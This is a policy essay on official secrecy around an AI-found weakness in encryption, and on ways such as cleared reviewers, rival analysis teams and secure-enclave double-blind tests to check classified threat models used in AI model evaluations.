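Suppose a ministry sends an encrypted message in 2026 that must stay secret until 2036, and a foreign agency records it. If the agency can break the encryption from 2032, it will read the message four years too early. If the ministry waits until 2030 to upgrade its encryption, a message sent just before then that must stay secret until 2040 will be exposed for eight years. The ministry therefore has a good reason to hurry, even though nobody can break the encryption in 2026. A shop has much less to worry about if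 its customers' card details expire in 2029, before the agency can read them.

The wording of the joint statement also leaves room for other explanations. To deny a threat that is "immediate and widespread" is not to deny one that is immediate but narrow. At least three kinds of discovery would fit both statements:

| Possible discovery | Who could use it in 2026 | What needs protecting first |
|---|---|---|
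| An attack that works but costs a fortune each time | A few states, against chosen targets | The most valuable secrets, at once |
| An attack that is still too slow for ordinary computers | Nobody, though states can store data | Anything that must stay secret for many years |
| A method that makes the job easier for a future quantum computer | Nobody until someone builds the computer | The same long-lived secrets, perhaps with more time |

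Whitehouse said that there was no immediate threat and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security". That makes the last two more likely, but a very expensive attack is still possible if he was thinking of the general public. The two statements can therefore be reconciled in more than one way, and outsiders cannot tell which way is correct. A hospital or bank needs to know that to decide what to upgrade first.

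### Guessing which encryption is weak

Cryptographers looked for clues in the NSA's guidance. Filippo Valsorda read it as a possible reason to stop using some elliptic curves with 256-bit keys sooner, particularly P-256 and Curve25519, according to Root.cz's *Cloudflare varuje před RSA a eliptickými křivkami, důkazy o prolomení ale chybí*. Such curves protect a lot of web traffic and many messaging apps.

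The NSA's list of approved stopgap methods accepts 3,072-bit RSA but requires a 384-bit elliptic curve. The best published general attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, and experts estimate that breaking 3,072-bit RSA takes roughly the same effort. A 384-bit curve should take about 2¹⁹² steps to break, so the agency requires a much larger safety margin from curves than from RSA.

This clue is weaker than it looks because the list dates from 2015, so an official who knew of no new discovery could have recommended the same stopgaps by copying the existing rules. Another cryptographer, Nadim Kobeissi, told Cybernews that the claim that 256-bit curves are broken "remains a hypothesis". Prince's advice does not narrow down the possibilities, because he included RSA, which the NSA still accepts as a stopgap.

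In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, Wang (2026) suspects that the NSA has known about a weakness in 256-bit curves for at least 11 years and exploited it, and that the agency spoke up only because AI models could now find it too. In 2015 the NSA dropped P-256 from its list and told suppliers who had not yet adopted elliptic curves not to spend much on doing so. Wang also asks how the agency could be confident that a brand-new attack would not soon work on larger curves.

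The NSA might have an innocent answer, for example that the computation needed for the attack clearly rises very fast with the size of the curve. Wang has no direct evidence, and he assumes that by November 2026 an AI model could produce every mathematical result humans have discovered, a very strong claim. But nobody outside can rule out his theory. The 2015 announcement caused similar speculation, which Koblitz and Menezes tried to assess in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*. With DES, outsiders did not learn until the 1990s that their suspicions about the S-boxes were wrong.

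The missing details also make it harder to judge the NSA's advice. One way to upgrade is a hybrid, which encrypts data with an old method and a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an adversary can break the old method and a 5% chance that it can break the new one. If the two are independent, the hybrid fails with a probability of:

0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, or one in 200.

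That is ten times safer than using the new method alone. But if the adversary can certainly break the old method, the hybrid fails 5% of the time, just as the new method would alone. According to Wang, the NSA and GCHQ have resisted hybrids as complicated and inefficient. Anthropic's result makes the question more pressing because it concerns a weakness in the new methods. Engineers can study that weakness in public, but they cannot compare it with any weakness in the old methods that is kept secret.

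### What other governments learned

Britain and Germany both responded to the American warning on 3 December, but with very different information:

| | Britain's NCSC | Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated basis | The US partner agency, through classified channels | Publications by AI companies and US agencies |
| The discovery | New, valid and separate from Anthropic's paper | No specific judgement |
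| The danger | No immediate threat, and not one for criminals | No immediate, widespread threat, but the BSI could not rule out a compromise in the foreseeable future |
| Advice | Keep to the timetable, with the most important systems upgraded by the end of 2030 | Switch "promptly and consistently" |

Deutschlandfunk's *BSI und US-Behörden raten wegen KI zu besserer Verschlüsselung* (2026) gives the BSI's grounds for advising better encryption. Claudia Plattner, president of the German agency, said the actual risk was "currently difficult to determine", according to Arab News' *Germany’s cybersecurity agency urges AI-proof encryption upgrades*. A well-read outsider could have written everything in the BSI's public statement, though the agency may have received a private briefing that it could not mention.

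Britain belongs to the Five Eyes and Germany does not, which may explain the difference. But Whitehouse said it was for the NSA to answer questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret. He did not say whether British mathematicians had checked the result. He also spoke of one discovery, while the NSA had spoken of several. If the NCSC accepted the American analysis without checking it, its confirmation is much weaker evidence than a second opinion would be.

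The European Union's AI Office, which oversees developers of general-purpose models, is in a weaker position than either. Under the EU's AI Act it can demand documents from developers and test their models, but it has no right to see an American agency's evidence. The EU has no spy agency and depends on what its member states choose to share. The office could ask OpenAI or Anthropic what their models had found, but a company that had promised the US government secrecy would have to either break that promise or refuse the office's request.

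### What voters and legislators cannot judge

The uncertainty cost the public money almost at once. Bitcoin, which uses elliptic curves to authorise payments, fell by as much as 14%, from about $59,300 shortly after Prince's posts to about $50,900 the next morning, according to *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* (Torpey, 2026). The whole cryptocurrency market lost about $200 billion in a day.

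Secrecy is not solely to blame for the fall in Bitcoin's price. If the NSA had announced that Bitcoin's curve was weak, the price might have fallen further, and with good reason. But if the discovery has nothing to do with that curve, people sold because officials would not say so.

A more lasting problem is that nobody outside can judge what should happen to the models. Delaying an unreleased model could give everyone time to upgrade if only that model can find the weakness, but it will achieve little if customers can already find it with a model on sale. Legislators would need to know which is true before judging whether a company had released a model too early. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the reported request to pause research was a sensible precaution or stopped the people best placed to find and repair other weaknesses.

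### The case for keeping quiet

The day before the warning, Prince argued that a result which broke modern encryption would be too sensitive to publish immediately, and that experts would first need to review it and share it carefully with the most important organisations. His case is strong because replacing encryption takes years and sometimes requires new hardware, whereas software makers can often fix an ordinary flaw within weeks. Publishing the method at the start would help attackers throughout those years.

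Even naming the affected cryptographic method could help others find the weakness. Researchers abandon most of their promising ideas because they don't know whether a solution exists. Once they know that a particular elliptic curve has a weakness, they can use their AI models to search for it.

Secrecy can also protect many people without their knowledge. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already covers about 70% of UK internet traffic, and that people who use reputable services and automatic updates will get it without doing anything. A few large companies can therefore carry out much of the upgrade while the details stay private.

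Other disclosures could cause different harms. If an AI institute published a threat model that relied on information from an informant inside a group, the group might identify the informant. If it published the step where most weapons programmes fail, it would tell the next group where to concentrate its efforts.

But the protection does not last. Suppose a rival company or state has a 10% chance each month of making the same discovery. The chance that nobody has done so after a year is 0.9¹², or 28%, and after four years it is less than 1%. Secrecy also does not protect data that adversaries have already stored, and thieves might steal the discovery. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology as saying that AI companies need to secure their models like "national security assets". So a delay is most useful if officials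 use it to help the right organisations upgrade.

### Which costs are avoidable?

A cost comes from secrecy itself if removing it would give an attacker something useful. Otherwise it comes from how officials administer the secret. By that test, many of the costs are at least partly avoidable:

| Who bears the cost | Hard to avoid | Avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Not seeing test questions based on classified facts | Not getting scores, settings or a way to challenge a mistake |
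| Researchers | Not seeing a working attack | Not knowing whether anyone independent has checked it |
| The public | Perhaps not knowing which encryption is affected | Getting two statements on one day without an explanation of how they fit together |
| Other governments | Not learning about sources and methods | Not getting a private briefing on what to upgrade first |

If officials were worried mainly about stored data, they could have said so on 2 December. Whitehouse said the next day that the discovery was valid, that it was separate from Anthropic's paper and that criminals were unlikely to be able to use it. If those facts were safe to publish then, they were probably safe to publish a day earlier.

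It is unclear how much of the secrecy is due to classification. The discoveries came from private companies, and the executive order on classified information does not ordinarily cover companies' own results. The NSA's analysis may well be secret, and the agency used classified channels to tell the NCSC. But OpenAI and Anthropic may be withholding their mathematics by choice, or because the NSA asked them to. In that case, the safeguards in the classification rules, such as the right to request a declassification review, would not apply to the companies' own copies.

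## Ways to share or test a classified threat model

Officials can show a classified threat model to a few selected people, or arrange a test whose result others can trust without seeing the threat model. These methods catch different mistakes, which is easiest to see by comparing how each handles the same ones.

Suppose an agency has counted 20 groups that are trying to cut off a town's water, and the count is secret. Larkfield, the invented developer, has a new model that raises a group's chance of stopping the pumps from 5% to 25%. As before, this raises the group's overall chance of success from one in 200 to one in 40, or by 2 percentage points. The agency multiplies the two figures:

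20 × 0.02 = 0.4 extra successful attacks

Officials treat anything above 0.3 as too dangerous, so they ask Larkfield to delay the model. But the count is wrong. Five of the 20 names are aliases of groups already on the list, and seven belong to groups that have only talked about an attack, which leaves eight. The agency has also missed four groups, so the correct number is 12. That gives 0.24, so by their own standard the officials have no reason to ask for a delay.

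### Sanitised versions for developers

Officials could give Larkfield a vaguer figure, such as "between 10 and 50 groups". Larkfield's engineers could check the multiplication, but the answer would be somewhere between 0.2 and 1, so they couldn't tell whether the model was above the threshold. They also couldn't discover the aliases.

A more useful sanitised version would leave out the number and explain how the agency arrived at it:

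- what a group must have done to count as "trying"
- the date of the count
- how confident the analysts are
- how many of the names rest on a single source
- whether any other agency disagrees

With the first item alone, an engineer or an academic could ask whether talk was enough, and seven names could be removed as a result. Some of these details might still reveal too much, particularly if there were only one or two groups.

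The NNSA's list of nuclear indicators shows that an agency can turn secret findings into something engineers can use. The list is much weaker evidence that outsiders can correct such findings, because Anthropic had no independent information to check it against.

### Clearances for company staff

A cleared employee could read the list itself. The June 2026 memorandum on national security AI directs agencies to help willing companies with vetting, but many of the people who understand a model best may not qualify. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a study of how the US government could bring in experts during an AI crisis, warns that the work will often require clearances open only to American citizens. It also found that even the government's faster hiring methods routinely take three to six months. Larkfield would therefore need to start the vetting process long before it had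 a model to test, since the government's early access lasts 30 days at most.

Foreign staff have had other reasons to worry. In June the government restricted foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's latest models, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation. Officials had earlier raised the idea of barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

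Cleared staff also need an approved building where they can read classified material. The Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* describes how the cost and uncertain return of building one deter companies from classified work. Officials in a hurry then choose companies that already have access. If the same happened with AI, only the largest developers would see the threat models.

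Suppose Larkfield gets a security clearance for one engineer. She reads the 20 names in a government office and compares them with the accounts her company has banned. She finds that two of the names used the same account, so they probably belong to one group. The agency could not have found this link in its own files.

She is less useful for catching the other mistakes. She has no training in judging informants, so she can't easily tell whether a reported plan is real or just a boast, and she can't ask her colleagues. Officials may also discount her opinion because her employer wants to release the model. If they reject it, American secrecy rules let her challenge the document's classification but not its accuracy.

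The DES case is some evidence that this remedy can improve the work, since IBM's scientists knew the secret and used it to design a better cipher. But outsiders then had to trust IBM as well as the NSA.

### Cleared reviewers from outside the agency

On 9 October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published the memo in which Mingyan Liu proposed outside assessors for the NSA's cyber benchmark. Liu would use federally funded research and development centres, which universities or non-profits typically run with government money. Their agreements with the agencies that sponsor them restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for income. Liu names four:

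- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

All four already have secure buildings and cleared specialists. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, which reprints the memo, gives the whole procedure:

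1. The agencies responsible under the June order write the secret benchmark and set the threshold, as they do now.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Defense Department assigns it to a suitable centre. The developer gives the centre access.
3. The centre runs the benchmark on isolated computers and keeps full logs.
4. It sends the government a classified report, which says for each standard whether the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or is undetermined.
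5. The NSA's director uses the report to make the final decision.

Liu suggests starting with about 15 to 30 evaluations a year and budgeting $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. Even the low estimate for later years is twice CAISI's annual budget, and Liu doubts that CAISI has the staff to do the work within 30 days.

A centre could avoid mistakes that the NSA's own testers might make in running the benchmark, and the "undetermined" verdict would help with models very close to the threshold. But the centres would only run models against the benchmark, and would not review the tasks or the threshold. In the water case, a centre would confirm that Larkfield's model raises a group's chance by 2 percentage points and multiply this by the agency's 20.

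Liu's precedent is FedRAMP, a federal programme in which independent assessors check the security of cloud services and government officials decide whether to accept the risk. This shows that one body can test and another decide. But FedRAMP's security standards are public, so a cloud company that fails can dispute the standard as well as the test.

Liu also argues that the centres have no stake in the result. That is fair about the developers, but all four centres have sponsors among the agencies that carry out the order. A centre that repeatedly embarrassed its sponsor could reasonably worry about losing its next contract. Liu concedes that the centres are not perfectly insulated, but considers them a significant improvement on the NSA checking models against its own standard.

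The Defense Department could fill the larger gap by asking a centre to review the threat model too. The committee that examined the 2006 bioterrorism assessment had a similar task and found errors in the mathematics that the department had missed. A reviewer with the 20 names and the reports behind them could find the five aliases and the seven groups that had only talked. The four missing groups would be much harder to find because they are not in the reports.

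### Dissent and rival teams inside government

Cleared officials in other agencies can start testing a threat model sooner than outsiders, since they may already have the evidence. A 2004 law requires America's Director of National Intelligence to have a process for alternative analysis, and to name someone who hears analysts' complaints about bias or poor methods. Agencies can also record dissent in the assessment itself. The Energy Department did so over Iraq's aluminium tubes, and its dissent was right but changed very little.

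A rival team does more than object, because it does the work again. In the water case it could even estimate how many groups everyone has missed. Suppose the second team draws up its own list without seeing the first. It finds six groups that are really trying, and four of them are among the eight genuine ones on the first list. The second team has therefore found half of the groups that the first team knew about. If it has also found about half of all the groups, its six imply a total of 12:

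8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12

The two lists contain ten different groups between them, so about two remain that neither team has seen. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

This works only if the two teams find groups independently. If both rely on the same informant, or if careless groups end up on both lists while careful ones appear on neither, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

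Who writes a competing assessment also matters. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, read its secret evidence on Soviet forces and write their own assessment. Most of the experts already thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union. Their report was more alarming than the CIA's, and several of Team B's claims about Soviet weapons turned out to be exaggerated.

A rival also needs enough staff to do the work. CISA, which helps build the cyber benchmark, is an obvious candidate, but the Trump administration has cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

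Larkfield would learn nothing from any of this unless somebody told it that the teams disagreed.

### Intelligence committees

Members of the US congressional intelligence committees can read secret assessments, question the officials who wrote them and put pressure on their agencies' budgets. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees GCHQ, has narrower powers, and the Prime Minister can keep material out of its published reports.

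These committees are good at finding out whether officials hid a disagreement. In the water case, a senator could ask whether anyone had produced a different count and learn that the rival team had counted 12. Checking the aliases would take someone weeks with the original reports. The Senate committee did this kind of work on Iraq's tubes, but it published its findings 16 months after the invasion.

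Legislators who learn a secret may not be able to explain it properly in public. On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a banking hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA, according to Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026). An unnamed official gave the Associated Press a milder account, in which the model identified weaknesses in sensitive government systems during a test. Identifying weaknesses is different from breaking in, so if both accounts describe the same exercise, the public still doesn't know which is more accurate.

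A committee could more easily find out how far the American testing programme has progressed. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that people should not fear that officials are hiding an important evaluation, because not much of one exists yet. One closed briefing could establish whether the NSA has a working benchmark and how many models it has tested. The committee could then publish the answers without revealing any of the test tasks.

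### Public tests that stand in for secret ones

An agency can also publish a harmless test that resembles the secret one. Scale AI's chemistry test, DualChem, might serve this purpose, since FedScoop reports that it is meant to help agencies judge the risk of using AI models in chemistry. There is no public evidence that it copies a classified test.

For the water attack, engineers could build a model pumping station and write tasks that need the same skills as stopping real pumps. Larkfield and anyone else could run them. They might find that the model raises the chance of completing the third step only to 15%, which would halve its effect:

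20 × 0.01 = 0.2

This is below the line, so a public test could overturn the decision even though the count was still wrong. But the agency might reply that its secret test is more realistic. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how well the two tests agree. Suppose the agency runs 30 models through both. The secret test flags ten, and the public test flags eight, including seven of those ten. The public test therefore misses three of the ten dangerous models and wrongly flags one of the other 20. The agency could publish these figures without revealing any test questions, though no agency appears to have done so.

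A stand-in test of models cannot measure how many groups are trying. To check its estimate of that number, the agency would have to test its analysts, which it could do by comparing their counts in old cases with what trials and defectors later revealed. If the analysts had counted 50 groups across five such cases, and only 30 turned out to be real, then a new count of 20 would suggest about 12 real groups. The agency could publish this track record even if the new count stayed secret. But trials and defectors never reveal every group, so the record would make the analysts look more inclined to overcount than they are.

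### NIST's testbed with withheld data

In July 2026 NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a testbed programme in which neither the public nor the developers see the test data. Under its plan (NIST, 2026), some participants provide a dataset and a task, and others provide a model. NIST runs the tests and publishes each model's name, its scores and the uncertainty in them.

This keeps developers from training on the test or reporting only their best results. But it requires everyone to trust NIST, which holds both the data and the models.

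AITE began with three tests and results from one model. The tests concern quantum dots (tiny crystals used in electronics), genomics and events in videos. NIST plans to expand it in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tasks, but has set no dates for the phases. NIST warns in its *FAQs* against expecting similar results on new data or tasks, because the programme still has so few tasks.

NIST treats what participants submit as controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. A water company could probably submit records of pump faults this way, but an intelligence agency could not submit its list of 20 groups. Publishing scores would also be risky for a test of dangerous abilities, because attackers could use them to choose a model.

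AITE could therefore help establish how good Larkfield's model is at handling pumps, but it would leave the count untouched.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look into. While NIST sees both sides' material, an enclave is designed so that nobody does.

Two features of the chip make this possible. It encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory, using a new key each time the enclave starts. It also contains a secret signing key from the manufacturer, which it can use to sign an attestation, a statement of exactly which software is running. The attestation identifies each piece of software by a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole file that changes if even one letter of the file does.

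Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how two organisations can use an enclave to test a private model with private questions. If the water agency and Larkfield did this, they would go through roughly these steps:

1. They agree on the test and on the only result that may come out, such as "over the line" or "not over the line".
2. One of them starts the enclave, often on a cloud company's computer. This side can switch the enclave off but gets no other advantage.
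3. Each asks the enclave for an attestation and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects. Ideally, each can rebuild the software from public code and check that it gets the same fingerprints.
4. If necessary, they exchange fake versions of the model and the questions, so that each can write code that will work with the other's real material.
5. Larkfield sends in its model and the agency sends in its questions, both encrypted.
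6. Each reviews the code that will run. Either may black out parts of its own code, as long as the hidden parts use only approved commands that cannot send data out.
7. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

Larkfield never sees the questions, and the agency never gets a copy of the model. Both have to trust the chip's manufacturer and trust that it isn't secretly working with the cloud company.

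In practice, both physical attacks and software flaws can undermine an enclave's protection. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes attacks that extract secrets from enclaves by attaching a device to the computer, so someone has to guard the building. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that an audit of an enclave system for WhatsApp found 28 problems, eight of them serious. In one, the system loaded some settings after taking the fingerprint, so the attestation did not cover them.

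### What the pilots tested

In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined tried the idea with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. The test used no secret material, with GPT-2, a public model from 2019, standing in for Anthropic's private models and five rows from a public biology dataset for the institute's questions. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether two organisations could agree on a test and run it together.

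The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with all the participants on a call. Moving the material, running the test and delivering the result took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time writing, reviewing and approving. Participants found the technical details overwhelming and asked for something simpler, like the padlock icon in a web browser.

The first test with real secrets took place in 2026. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it with prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that writes AI benchmarks. The prompts covered subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and violent crime, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private prompts. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced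 the results that August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, with government tests and cybersecurity in mind. The technical report explains the method but gives no scores.

It also reports important gaps in the test. The engineers could not rewrite the model using only public code, so AVERI had to accept some of Google's code without inspecting it. Outsiders could not rebuild all the software to check the fingerprints. Google also ran the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* lists Google among the early funders of OpenMined, whose software coordinated the test. The test is therefore better evidence that an enclave can prevent accidental leaks than that it could stop a determined developer from cheating.

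*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype whose enclave signs and publishes a record linking the test result to the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions. A customer could later check that the model answering them is the one that got the published score. The prototype was slow and expensive because it used ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of words), compared with $0.12 for the same model on a graphics chip without an enclave. Newer graphics chips have their own enclaves, which OpenMined's pilots used and which should slow a test by less than 5%.

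None of these tests used classified information. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to do research with OpenMined on evaluations in which data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) mentions national security as one possible reason for the confidentiality. A classified test would probably also need a computer system approved for classified information, like the Top Secret cloud where the NNSA tested Claude.

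### What an enclave cannot prove

Suppose the agency puts its count of groups into the enclave along with its questions. The enclave measures how much Larkfield's model helps, multiplies that by the count, and reports only whether the result is over 0.3.

The agency could publish a fingerprint of the count beforehand, so that it could not change the count later. It would first have to combine the count with a long random number, because otherwise Larkfield could calculate the fingerprint of every number from 1 to 1,000 and see which one matched.

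Larkfield could then be confident that the enclave had used the agency's number and followed the agreed formula, but not that the number was correct. The answer would be 0.4 if the agency entered 20 and 0.24 if it entered 12. The chip would sign either answer, because an attestation covers which software ran on which data, and the chip cannot check how many groups exist.

The same is true of the rest of a threat model. If the agency wrongly believed that breaking into the office network was the hardest step, it could test that skill flawlessly and still approve a model that was very good at stopping pumps.

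Even a one-word answer can reveal part of the secret. If Larkfield knows that its model adds 2 percentage points and that the line is 0.3, then "over the line" means there are more than 15 groups. If it then submitted a weakened version that adds only 1 point, "not over" would mean there are 30 or fewer. In principle, four more versions would reveal the exact number. The agency would therefore have to limit the number of tests or keep the line secret.

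An enclave can help check the count if another party supplies evidence. The agency could enter its 20 names, and Larkfield its records of banned accounts. The enclave would search for names that had used the same account and report any matches to the agency. This would do the cleared engineer's job without showing her the names or revealing Larkfield's other customers to the agency. Finding no matches would mean little, since the groups might use another company's model or none at all.

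### Challenging the number of groups

Larkfield could challenge the count without ever seeing it if officials combined a sanitised explanation, a cleared reviewer and an intelligence committee. In the water case it might go like this:

1. The agency publishes what it means by "trying", when it made the count and whether any other agency disagrees.
2. Larkfield objects that talk alone should not count. A university researcher who studies such groups points out that they often change their names.
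3. A research centre reads the objections, the list and the original reports. It removes seven groups and five aliases, which leaves eight.
4. A rival team in another agency makes its own list. By comparing the two lists, the centre estimates that there are 12 groups in all.
5. The agency either accepts 12 or explains in writing why it does not. The committee gets both the centre's report and the agency's answer.
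6. The centre announces that the objections changed the result and that Larkfield's model is no longer over the line.

Larkfield would learn from the announcement that the new count is 15 or lower, which is a small leak. The names, the sources and the exact number would stay secret.

The arrangement would fail without the published definition, the reviewer or the committee. The researcher needs the definition to know what to object to, and nobody outside the agency could act on the objection unless a reviewer had read the list. The committee is needed because an agency can ignore a reviewer. For the same reason, the agency that made the count should not choose or pay the reviewer.

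Liu's proposal comes closest to providing the reviewer. However, the centre would need permission to question the threat model, and someone other than the NSA would have to handle the contract. No government appears to have announced a procedure like this for AI.

Checking the number of groups would not have to delay new models much, because that number doesn't depend on which model is being tested. A reviewer could check it once or twice a year, and officials could use the corrected figure for every model until the next review.
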